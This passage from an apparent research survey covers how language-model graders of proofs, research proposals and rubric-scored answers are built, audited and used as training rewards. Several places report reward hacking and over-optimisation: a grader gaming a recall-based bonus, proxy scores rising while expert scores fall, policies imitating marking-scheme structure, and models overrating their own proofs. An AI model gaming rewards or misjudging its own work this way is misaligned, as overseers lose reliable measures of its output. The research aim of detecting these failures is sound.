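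Of the 30 slices they audited this way, 18 passed. The audit took less than 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 for marking everything by hand, and the final training set had 20,904 labelled proofs. Unanimity alone would not have been enough, because in a slice where GPT-5-mini had reworded solutions to problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), people agreed with only about four of the 13 unanimous rejections they checked. In the slices that passed, people agreed with the models 94.3% of the time on average. This figure is probably slightly too high, since the researchers chose the slices for high agreement on the same samples. The filter also removed the proofs that the models disagreed about, which are likely to include many of the hardest.

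Because Yang and colleagues started from the same 8-billion-parameter model as the Open Proof Corpus grader, they could compare the two on each other's tests:

| Grader | Open Proof Corpus test | ProofVerifier test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Trained on the Open Proof Corpus | 82.0% | 64.6% |
| Trained on the ProofVerifier labels | 75.7% | 76.8% |

The grader trained on expert labels gained 11 points on its own test but lost 7 on the other test, while the one trained on audited machine labels gained about 5 points on both. The most likely reason is the variety in the training proofs. When Yang and colleagues removed the varied methods of writing proofs, accuracy on their own test fell from 76.8% to 69.9%, below the untrained model, although this also removed two thirds of the data. Larger models gained more from the same training, and accuracy on that test rose from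 72.5% to 82.4% for a model with 32 billion parameters.

Part of the drop from one test to another may come from different standards of correctness. Dekoninck and colleagues told model graders to accept a proof that would earn 5 marks out of 7. Mahdavi and colleagues required 6 when they turned the marks in ProofBench into verdicts, and Yang and colleagues required 7. A grader that has learned to accept proofs worth 5 marks will appear to make mistakes on a test that requires 7, even if it finds every flaw.

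Accuracy also doesn't show how many flawed proofs a grader accepts. On the ProofVerifier test, the trained 8-billion-parameter grader rejected about 57% of the wrong proofs, up from 44%, so it still accepted more than two in five. On ProofBench, its accuracy rose from 59.3% to 67.5%, but fewer than 30% of the proofs in that set earned at least 6 marks, so a grader that rejected every proof would have scored over 70%.

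### Real judgement or learned style

Mahdavi and colleagues argue that much of these graders' apparent skill could come from superficial cues. They wrote a rule that calls a proof correct only if it contains a line of three hyphens and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". The rule was right on 65% of the Open Proof Corpus test. It works because language models often fail at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with hyphens. They also trained a small classifier on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text, and it reached 75%.

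The 65% is weak evidence against the test, because rejecting every proof scores 63%. The 75% is stronger evidence, because a classifier that cannot follow an argument beat the untrained 8-billion-parameter model and Claude Sonnet 4, which both scored about 71%. It still fell well short of the trained grader's 84%. The result shows that the test rewards shortcuts, but the trained grader may not have used them.

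The better evidence comes from a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, trained on the corpus and tested on two other collections. One has 204 competition proofs with unusually reliable human verdicts. The other has solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. For each of these problems, Mahdavi and colleagues included equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, so a grader can't benefit from knowing which subjects are hard.

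| Grader | Precision, proofs | Correct proofs accepted | Precision, answers | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 22.9% | 100% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Ordinary instructions, after training | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Strict instructions, no training | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |

Training more than doubled the grader's precision on proofs but had no clear effect on solutions with numerical answers, where the two-point rise is within the variation between runs. Calculated from the table, the number of wrong solutions accepted fell by about three quarters in both collections. The grader still accepted nearly all the correct proofs, but it also stopped accepting about three quarters of the correct numerical solutions, so on those it had become much stricter without getting better at telling right from wrong. Strict instructions had almost the same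 effect as training.

Mahdavi and colleagues think that training mostly improved the model's calibration and taught it to reject proofs that look wrong, for instance because they lack justifications. If so, the model did well on the competition proofs because correct ones have a recognisable style. This is plausible because Gemini wrote most of the correct proofs in that collection.

The trained grader rejected five in six of the solutions with right answers. Some of these rejections may have been correct, since a solution can reach the right answer despite a serious gap, and nobody marked the reasoning in these solutions. But even on the hardest olympiad problems in *ProcessBench*, only about half of the solutions with right answers contained a wrong step. Unless the solutions here were far worse, the grader also rejected sound ones.

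Separating the two readings requires tests in which style carries no information. One method is to rewrite the proofs. Yang and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro rewrite their test proofs in the style of an internet forum, a textbook and a research article while keeping the logic. The trained grader's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 58.2%, 68.5% and 67.5% respectively. The untrained model's accuracy fell almost as far, so training didn't cause the dependence on style, but the advantage from training also shrank, from 5.2 points to between 1.5 and 3.3. Forum posts leave a lot out, however, so the rewriting may have introduced real gaps into some complete proofs.

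The opposite method keeps a proof's style and changes its logic. Ospanov and colleagues took reference solutions to the six USAMO problems of 2025 and planted errors in them, such as applying a lemma without justification, each matched to a deduction in the marking scheme. Appearance gives a grader little help in finding these errors. None of the 20 models they tested agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. Agreement between the experts was 0.76 on quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in marks more than small ones. The test was small, with 48 solutions to six problems, and planted errors may differ from the ones models make by themselves. The clearest test of whether training on expert labels teaches judgement would be to compare a grader's marks before and after that training on matched pairs of this kind, where the two proofs differ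 only in the flaw. Nobody has yet done this.

### Marking schemes

A language model can grade proofs much better or worse depending on what it reads alongside them. For ProofBench, Ma and colleagues gave both the experts and the models a marking scheme for each problem. One problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a non-real root. Its scheme gives one mark for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two for each of the three remaining parts, so a proof with a flawed final lemma can earn at most five of the seven marks. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the schemes from reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of them reasonable. The experts used the schemes as a guide and gave full credit to valid proofs that took another route.

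The table shows how far o3's marks were from the experts' on average, without any training:

| Material given to o3 | Average error in marks | Average excess over the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| With a reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| With a marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| With both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

Taking the median of five runs reduced the error slightly further, to 0.926. Most of the improvement came from marking poor proofs more accurately. Without the extra material, o3 overmarked proofs that deserved 0 to 2 marks by an average of 1.7 marks. It is apparently easier for a model to recognise sensible steps in a proof than to judge how far those steps go towards the goal.

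Some of this agreement comes from o3 and the experts using the same marking scheme. When Ma and colleagues generated a new scheme with the same model and instructions, o3's marks moved further from the experts'. They also read 50 solutions on which repeated runs had differed from the experts' mark by at least two points. The grader had overrated proofs that followed the scheme's structure or used sophisticated machinery, even when a central claim was false, and had underrated some sound proofs for leaving out trivial details. Training against such a grader would reward a policy for imitating the scheme's structure.

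Extra material seems to matter less when a model only has to judge whether a proof is correct. Giving models a reference solution changed their accuracy on the Open Proof Corpus by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed. A theorem that nobody has proved has no reference solution, and any marking scheme for it would be guesswork.

Grading proofs step by step did not help either. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judge each step of the ProofBench proofs separately and accept a proof only if every step passed. Precision rose from 74% to 89%, but the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 79% to 36%. Such a fall would be expected if the model had even a small chance of rejecting each sound step, because a long proof has many steps.

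### University mathematics

Olympiad problems need ingenuity but little knowledge, and they have circulated widely on the internet. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 245 harder problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams and similar sources. Experts with doctoral-level training marked 888 proofs written by language models. They read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. The labels in PRM800K and *ProcessBench* stop at the first error, which in a long proof may be a minor slip several pages before the fatal error.

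A grader in this test has to give a verdict and explain it. Another language model then compares the explanation with the expert's analysis, a comparison on which it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. These are the results for some of the leading models of July 2026:

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
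| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

The models varied widely in strictness, and most accepted too many flawed proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more than three in five of them. GPT-5.5 was much stricter, but it also rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs, and nearly all of those 95 wrong rejections were for trivial matters such as notation or a conventional omission. When a rejection counted only if the model explained it soundly, the share of flawed proofs rejected fell by an average of 12 percentage points across the eleven models tested. This is direct evidence that scoring verdicts alone overstates how well a grader judges proofs.

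These figures are for proofs chosen to be hard to grade. Kong and colleagues had a smaller model judge each candidate several times and dropped the proofs on which its verdicts were clear-cut. The error rates still matter if hard problems produce proofs like these. At GPT-5.5's error rates, 75% of accepted proofs would be valid if half of all attempts were valid, but only 13% would be if one in twenty attempts were valid. Mahdavi and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. They generated 48 attempts at two of the hardest USAMO problems with GPT-OSS-120B, and GPT-5 accepted seven, all of which had critical errors. Using the majority of five verdicts did not fix this, nor did providing a reference solution, even though GPT-5 is much stronger than GPT-OSS-120B.

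Training on expert labels made a large difference here. Kong and colleagues started from an open 35-billion-parameter model and added one ingredient at a time, testing each version on 94 marked proofs that they had kept out of training:

| Version of the grader | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Rewarded for the right verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
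| Rewarded for the explanation as well | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| With more expert-marked proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| With repaired proofs as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accepting only if eight passes agree | 79.4% | 85.0% |

The last version scored 82.1 on a balanced measure, the harmonic mean of its two rates, while GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 on the same proofs. The biggest improvement came from adding repaired proofs. Most of the difficult proofs that the experts had marked were wrong, so training on them taught the grader to reject. Models corrected the flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and training on the corrected versions restored the balance. Rewarding the explanation also helped, but the test set is so small that a five-point rise may reflect only two or three proofs.

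The last step barely changed the acceptance rates for valid and flawed proofs, which shows that the eight verdicts on each proof were strongly correlated. If the passes had erred independently, all eight would have accepted a valid proof only 19% of the time and almost never a flawed one.

The result is weaker evidence of transfer than of the labels' value. The held-out proofs were new to the grader, but the training proofs came from the same set of problems, so the grader may have learned the common mistakes on each problem from other attempts. Kong and colleagues also used this grader to mark the models' own attempts at the 245 problems. GPT-5.5 came first, with 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on the doctoral ones, though these scores include the grader's errors.

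### Judging one's own work

Kong and colleagues compared how well eleven models proved and judged proofs on 31 doctoral-level problems, and found that the two skills were only weakly related. The rank correlation between success at proving and the balanced score for judging was 0.21. Better provers rejected more of the flawed proofs (a correlation of 0.78), but they also tended to reject more valid ones.

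Models seem especially unreliable when grading their own proofs. In the Open Proof Corpus, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly and between 84.8% and 87.8% of those by three other models. Gemini-2.5-Pro and o4-mini were also least accurate on their own proofs, while Qwen3, an open model, was most accurate on its own. Ma and colleagues broke down the results of three graders by who wrote the proof and found all three less reliable on their own, although o3 marked its own proofs too low on average. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026), which covers proofs that Rust programs behave correctly, compared how often graders wrongly accepted work by their own model family and work by others. The rate for their own family was 9.6 points higher with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 7.7 points higher with Gemini 3 Flash, but no different with GPT-5.2.

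A natural explanation is that a model which relies on a false lemma when writing a proof will also accept it when marking. The bias matters because using one model for both jobs is cheapest, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* trained a model to assess its own proofs. The bias varies between models, which suggests it isn't inevitable, but a developer should measure it before relying on self-assessment.

### Checking graders with Lean

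A computer can check the steps of a proof written in Lean, but in 2025 few models could write such proofs well. Dekoninck and colleagues compared Lean proofs with proofs in ordinary prose on 114 Putnam problems. Goedel-Prover-V2, the best openly available Lean model they considered, solved less than 19%, while Gemini-2.5-Pro solved almost 83% in prose. Seed-Prover, a private multi-step system, had reached 50% on the full set of Putnam problems.

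By late 2026, according to *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), Lean had become a practical way to check research mathematics, and language models were increasingly translating statements, guiding the search for proofs and revising their own Lean code in response to the computer's checks. It is less clear how often they can formalise an ordinary proof, and at what cost.

This gives developers a way to audit graders in mathematics. They can have an AI system translate a sample of the accepted proofs into Lean and see which ones the computer confirms. Confirmation is strong evidence that the grader was right. A failure is much weaker evidence that it was wrong, because, as *LeanTutor* (2026) points out, an error message may come from a wrong step or from a wrong translation of a correct one. The system in *LeanSide* (2026) checked 137 proofs that experts had also marked. It rarely passed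 a bad proof, but of the 56 that were fully correct, it flagged 11 as wrong and 4 as incomplete. At these rates, if a grader accepted 100 proofs and all were sound, a human would still have to read about 27 of them after the audit, rather than all 100.

The translation has to be faithful to the original, or the audit measures something else. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports that a Lean statement often covers a narrower range of cases than the original, as when a theorem about all real numbers becomes one about whole numbers. The paper tests statements with specific numbers and looks for assumptions that contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. These tests found errors that every language-model judge had missed, though a statement can pass them and still be wrong. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* uses a language model to judge whether the Lean statement matches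 the paper's. Some judgement is therefore still needed, but comparing two statements is a much smaller task than checking a twenty-page proof.

A capable translator may also fill a gap in the argument without flagging it. Lean will then confirm the theorem even though the written proof was flawed, and the audit will count the grader's acceptance of that proof as correct. Monte Carlo labels have the same weakness when a strong model recovers from a wrong step. Translating one step at a time, as *LeanTutor* does, makes such repairs easier to notice.

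Lean can also supply the training labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) used it to label every step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language, then trained graders on those labels. The graders read prose and don't need Lean. On four of five benchmarks, they beat graders trained the same way on PRM800K's human labels. PRM800K consists mostly of problems with short answers, so some of the advantage may come from training on proofs rather than from Lean's labels, and *LeanPRM* acknowledges that it can't yet separate the two effects. The flawed examples were all Claude's own mistakes, which may leave a grader unprepared for other writers' errors.

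## Expert judgement outside mathematics

Judges of olympiad proofs give the same verdict about nine times in ten. Experts in other fields can agree much less often, for example on whether a research plan is worth pursuing. In such fields, how often a grader agrees with experts means little unless we also know how often the experts agree with each other.

### Research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured both rates for AI safety research proposals in *TASTE*. They had a language model write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores.

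The first scores made poor labels. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same question, the others shared that preference only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not help, as agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only for revised preferences that the researcher also reported holding with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two who had not joined that discussion, so the rise doesn't simply come from one person persuading another.

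For the final benchmark, they kept only confident preferences in which the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. They estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of these labels. A more common calculation, which uses only researchers who scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. The 60% is weak evidence of skill. A guessing model's score on 92 pairs has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so if all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have reached about 60% on average. But Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. Guessing explains that pattern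 less easily. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

A grader could score higher than the human figure of 77%. If one proposal in each pair really is better and researchers err independently, the calculation used for the olympiad judges implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then match 87% of the labels, and Fable 5's 60% match rate would mean it chose the better proposal 64% of the time.

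When researchers disagree about which proposal is better, whether there is a right answer depends on why they disagree. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time could settle these. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work on future systems, which only later research could settle. Another 21% came from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty, and in those cases there may be no correct label for a grader to learn.

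A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The schedule did allow ten minutes each, with 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals. Both the human and the model results might therefore improve with more effort. A larger benchmark would also reduce statistical uncertainty. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one, SoundnessBench, from 1,099 real research proposals. They derived its labels from reviewers' comments and added judgements on 327 proposals by experts who saw only the proposals themselves.

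Fable 5 did much worse when both proposals answered the same question. It matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched only about four of the other 18. On same-question pairs, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although both people and models were instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Some models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places.

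### From a rubric to a reward

Developers can ask experts for a rubric, a written list of criteria for marking a solution, instead of an overall verdict. HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses physicians' rubrics to evaluate answers about health. *GDPval* (2025), a test of economically valuable work, also relies on expert judgement and has an automatic grader. *Idea2Plan* (2025) took research ideas from 200 papers at a leading machine-learning conference and gave each idea a rubric with the main components of a valid research plan. It also separately tests how reliably language models apply such rubrics compared with experts.

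To turn a rubric into a reward, a developer gives each criterion a weight $w_i$ and has a language model mark whether the solution meets it, with $m_i=1$ if it does and 0 if not. A simple version of the reward is

$$R=\max\left(0,\;\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}\right).$$

The denominator is the highest possible total, so the reward lies between 0 and 1. Criteria for harmful content have negative weights. As an invented example, suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-month-old baby with a temperature of 38.5 °C:

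| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical care at once | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks whether the baby is feeding and alert | +3 | No | Yes |
| Lists symptoms that call for an ambulance | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin, which is dangerous for babies | −6 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.7** | **0.4** |

Training on these rewards would favour reply A. But if the marking model overlooks the aspirin, reply B gets a perfect 1.0. The ranking also depends on the weights. With a weight of −2 for aspirin, reply B would get 0.8 and come first, even with every criterion marked correctly. A rubric directs attention to specific points, so it helps with disagreements that come from careless reading. It can't settle disagreements about what matters most, because people will disagree about the weights instead.

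Experts' time limits how many rubrics a developer can collect, so Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, had a language model write them. The model compared wrong solutions with the correct answers and described the error in each solution, which produced about 250 errors to look for in each subject. To grade a new solution, another model call picks out the relevant keywords, then checks the solution for the errors filed under them. The grader rejects the solution if it finds any.

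These rubrics improved detection of wrong solutions in software, mathematics and chemical engineering, raising classification accuracy by up to 11.6%. Weir and colleagues also used the rubrics as a training reward. The resulting models were up to 45% more accurate than models trained with a general LLM judge, and nearly matched models trained on an answer key while using about a fifth as many known answers.

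The more errors a grader checks for, the more likely it is to reject a sound solution, just as a step-by-step grader is more likely to raise a false alarm on a long solution. With 20 independent checks and a false-alarm rate of 2% on each, the grader would reject about a third of sound solutions. The method also requires knowing which solutions are wrong before it can describe their errors. The experiments therefore show that rubrics can get more use out of an existing answer key, but they don't test subjects where experts dispute the answer.

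### Learning from written criticism

A grader learns very little from a preference between two answers about the reason for it. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied graders that write a critique of two answers and then choose the better one. The usual training rewards only the choice, and a guess is right half the time. The team compared the graders' critiques with human critiques and found that 26% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

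In one example, a grader compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It calls both factually correct and prefers the first for its clearer structure. The human also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors. A reward based only on which answer the grader chose would reinforce its false claim that both were correct.

Their method, RM-NLHF, adds a bonus for giving similar reasons to the human's. If the grader writes in the required format, its reward is

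$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{for the wrong choice,}\\ 1 & \text{for the right choice with } S\le 0.5,\\ 1+\lambda & \text{for the right choice with } S>0.5.\end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus, and $S$ measures how far the main points of the two critiques overlap. $S$ is the harmonic mean of the share of the grader's points that the human also made and the share of the human's points that the grader found. If the human makes two points and the grader makes three, with one in common, the shares are 1/3 and 1/2, so $S=0.4$ and there is no bonus. If the grader had made only the shared point, $S$ would be 0.67. Wang and colleagues also considered using the second share alone, but it tended to cause reward hacking, presumably because a grader can raise it by listing every fault it can think of.

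Another language model has to measure this overlap, and it was much more accurate when it had the human critique. In a small sample of 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled, GPT-5-mini judged 86% correctly when it compared them with the human's main points, but only 49% when it assessed them directly.

Few datasets contain written critiques, so the researchers trained another model to predict the bonus on the rest of their 164,000 comparisons. They kept updating this model as the grader changed, because a fixed version became less accurate during training. Giving the bonus only where critiques existed worked worse than giving no bonus.

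Agreement with human preferences improved modestly. The 7-billion-parameter grader's seven benchmark scores average 63.4%, compared with 61.6% for the same grader trained without the bonus. The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven scores. All seven scores rose even though the critiques came from only one of the datasets, so some of what the grader learned carried over to other kinds of comparison.

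The difference was much larger when the graders chose among programs. On HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, single samples were right 77.1% of the time. Choosing the best of eight with RM-NLHF raised this to 86.0%, while using the grader trained only on choices lowered it to 75.0%. Wang and colleagues also used each grader to train a copy of the same chatbot model. Four language-model judges preferred the answers of the chatbot trained with RM-NLHF in 52% of comparisons and the other chatbot's answers in 39%, with the rest tied. No people judged these answers. Length bias is unlikely to explain the preference, because the preferred chatbot wrote shorter answers.

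Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, asked how much written feedback can reduce expert labour. They used a stronger language model in place of a human expert. Claude Opus 4.1 assessed Qwen3-8B's short stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for AI alignment experiments. In each case, the grader was a copy of the weaker model. The weaker model trained against this grader for a while, then the stronger model wrote assessments of its latest work, and the grader learned from those before training continued.

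The researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using up to about 100,000 assessments. This raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured what share of that gain each cheaper method recovered:

| How the grader used the expert's assessments | Stories: gain recovered | Stories: saving in assessments | Plans: gain recovered | Plans: saving in assessments |
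|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| Through a rubric in its instructions | up to 35% | 50 times fewer | about 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Through fine-tuning on the full text | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |

Fine-tuning also recovered the full gain for stories, but it reduced the number of assessments needed only by a factor of three. Rubrics required few resources, but they helped only with stories. Haiku graded plans as well with its original instructions as with the rubric, perhaps because it had already learned most of what the rubric contained.

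The written feedback made a clear difference. In the story experiment, a grader trained on only the scores from the same number of assessments led to over-optimisation within 200 training steps after every update. The proxy score kept rising while the expert's score fell. A grader trained on only the written feedback did as well as one trained on both, so training on text alone suits fields where experts find it easier to explain a fault than to score it.

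Even with these savings, human experts would have a lot of work to do. The lighter fine-tuning schedule for plans started with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 at each update. At the ten minutes per proposal in *TASTE*, the first 4,500 assessments would take 750 hours. Human experts also disagree, while Ye and Benton used one model with one set of instructions as the expert in each experiment. They ran each method only once or twice. The results are good evidence for collecting written reasons along with scores, but the exact savings may not carry over to people.

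### Rewards from a reference answer

Experts can also write one good answer to each question in advance, so that a grader has the easier job of comparing other answers with it. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, tested this with university exam questions from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. They removed the multiple-choice options so that models had to write their own answers. Fixed rules could check only about 45% of the answers, so a language model compared each one with the reference. Two models agreed closely in these comparisons, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.88. However, the models may share errors, and Su and colleagues did not compare this agreement with experts' verdicts.

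A rival approach uses the reference answer without any grader. The policy writes its reasoning $z$ for a question $p$, and the developer calculates how likely the policy then is to write the reference answer $a^*$:

$$R(z)=\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid p,z)=\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(a^*_t\mid p,z,a^*_{<t}).$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the reference answer, each predicted from the question, the reasoning and the tokens before it. Reasoning gets a higher reward if it makes the reference answer easier to predict. The policy scores its own reasoning, so there is no reward model that must be trained and might fail to transfer. But the method only works during training, on questions with reference answers, so it can't choose among solutions to a new problem.

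The logarithm matters for long answers. Suppose a reference answer has 200 tokens, and better reasoning raises each token's probability from 0.70 to 0.75. The probability of the whole answer rises from about $10^{-31}$ to $10^{-25}$, so a reward equal to that probability is practically zero in both cases. The logarithm rises from −71 to −58, a difference easily large enough to train on.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares such rewards on two datasets with short, checkable answers and two with long answers that no program can check. The table shows the results for Llama, one of the two 3-billion-parameter models they trained, on MATH and on a collection of written proofs. The third column gives the average log-probability per token of the reference proof, where higher is better.

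| Training | MATH: right answers | Proofs: log-probability | Proofs: tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | −1.287 | 474 |
| Rewarding right answers | 42.7% | – | – |
| Rewarding the probability of the reference | 44.2% | −1.286 | 470 |
| Rewarding its log-probability | 43.3% | −1.112 | 9 |
| Imitating references without reasoning | 14.4% | −1.113 | 5 |

On MATH, the log-probability reward did as well as checking the answers when the model always wrote its most likely next token. When the model sampled at random, as best-of-N requires, it got 34.7% of answers right with the log-probability reward and 41.4% with checking.

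On proofs, only the log-probability reward improved on the original model, but it did so by nearly eliminating the reasoning, which shrank to nine tokens, including the markers around it. The trained model's result then matched that of a model trained to imitate the reference proofs. Reasoning also collapsed with the other model and with the other set of long answers, which contained general instructions instead of proofs.

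Kwiatkowski and colleagues can explain this only partly. Before training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher probability of the reference answer, so the first updates favoured shorter reasoning. The reasoning later became longer again for short answers, but never for long ones. Penalising short reasoning kept it long but made the results worse. Training the model beforehand to reason and then write proofs also kept the reasoning long, but did not improve on imitation. They note that earlier work with a related reward beat imitation on long answers after about ten times as much training.

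The choice of reward may also be to blame. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, studied a related reward, the average probability of the reference tokens, under which reasoning also became short and repetitive. Most tokens in an answer are easy to predict without any reasoning, so they dominate the average. Their best variant gives each token's probability a weight based on how hard the token was to predict without reasoning:

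$$R(z)=\sum_t w_t\,\pi_\theta(a^*_t\mid p,z,a^*_{<t}),\qquad w_t\propto-\log\pi_{\text{base}}(a^*_t\mid p,a^*_{<t}).$$

A token with a baseline probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with 0.1 gets 2.3. Reasoning also gets no reward unless it does better than no reasoning. With these changes, the reasoning stayed long throughout training, and a language-model judge rated its quality as stable or improving.

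An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the weighted reward scored 76% on GSM8K, compared with 65% with the average-probability reward and 29% with imitation alone. On two tests of factual knowledge, the weighted reward improved on imitation by less than a point. The training data covered a wide range of questions, but most of the nine standard benchmarks had answers that are easy to check. These results show that the collapse is avoidable, but they are weaker evidence that the reasoning improves long expert answers.

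Neither study measured whether the policy wrote better proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured the probability of the reference proof, which a policy can raise by learning how reference proofs are typically worded. The reward also favours one expert's answer over equally good alternatives. This matters little when the answer is a number, but there may be several defensible diagnoses or research plans.

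### Agreement and training

A developer might hope to find out whether a grader is safe to train on by measuring its agreement with experts first. Ye and Benton derive a condition for the first steps of training. If $A_{\text{proxy}}$ is the amount by which the grader's score for a solution exceeds the average for the same task, a small update changes the expected expert score by approximately

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}}\approx\eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{proxy}}\big],$$

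where $\eta$ is the size of the update. The expert's score should therefore rise if the two scores correlate among solutions to the same task. In their experiments, this correlation was useful for choosing between similar graders, though measuring it took about a thousand expert assessments. It did not guarantee success. In later rounds, the expert's score sometimes fell even while the correlation was positive, and the correlation itself shrank as training changed the policy's work. An agreement study done beforehand can't measure this decline, because the solutions that cause it don't exist yet.

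Fable 5 matched 60% of the labels in *TASTE* overall, but that figure would overstate its usefulness to a developer training with GRPO or similar methods. These methods compare several answers to the same question, which are often close in quality. Most pairs in *TASTE* answered different questions, and every pair had to differ by at least two points on a five-point scale. On same-question pairs, Fable 5 matched only about four labels in 18.

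Low agreement doesn't rule a grader out, however. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, training can succeed with a grader that only slightly favours better work, provided its errors are random. Haiku's own grading, without expert feedback, recovered 39% of the possible gain for research plans, although the researchers needed the expert's scores to know when to stop. But an agreement percentage alone doesn't show whether a grader's errors are random or consistent.

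Agreement also measures only how well a grader predicts experts' opinions. Baig and colleagues cite other work that judges research ideas by later citations or experimental results. These measures have faults too and take longer to collect, but they can reveal mistakes that most experts share. A grader that matched every label in *TASTE* could still favour projects that fail, because the labels record which proposals researchers preferred, not how the research turned out.

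## Sampling and search guided by learned scores

A developer with an imperfect grader can leave the policy unchanged and spend more computation on each problem. The system can write more solutions and keep the highest-scoring one, compare solutions in pairs, or use scores to decide which unfinished solutions to continue. These methods can find a better solution than a single attempt would, but they also create more chances for a grading error to select a wrong solution, most of all when a search uses the grader at every step.

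### Choosing among more samples

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues published an early example of best-of-N losing accuracy when N is too large. Their policy and verifier had 6 billion parameters each. Accuracy on GSM8K rose as they increased the number of solutions per problem to 400, then began to fall. They suggest that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. A turning point near 400 would fit a verifier that badly overrates about one solution in several hundred. They mostly used 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit with modest compute.

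Cobbe and colleagues also got better results from a large policy with a small verifier than from a small policy with a large verifier. They took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics instead of checking solutions thoroughly. The policy has to keep producing varied solutions. Training it for longer on the same examples improved its single attempts but reduced the number of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts.

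When a grader only accepts or rejects, a solution accepted after many rejections should be trusted less. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that the share of false positives among accepted solutions grew with the number of attempts needed. A long run of rejections suggests a hard problem, where the grader's precision is low. The best number of attempts can therefore be small, as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* found. If a wrong submission does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should submit nothing once fewer than half of the accepted solutions are likely to be correct.

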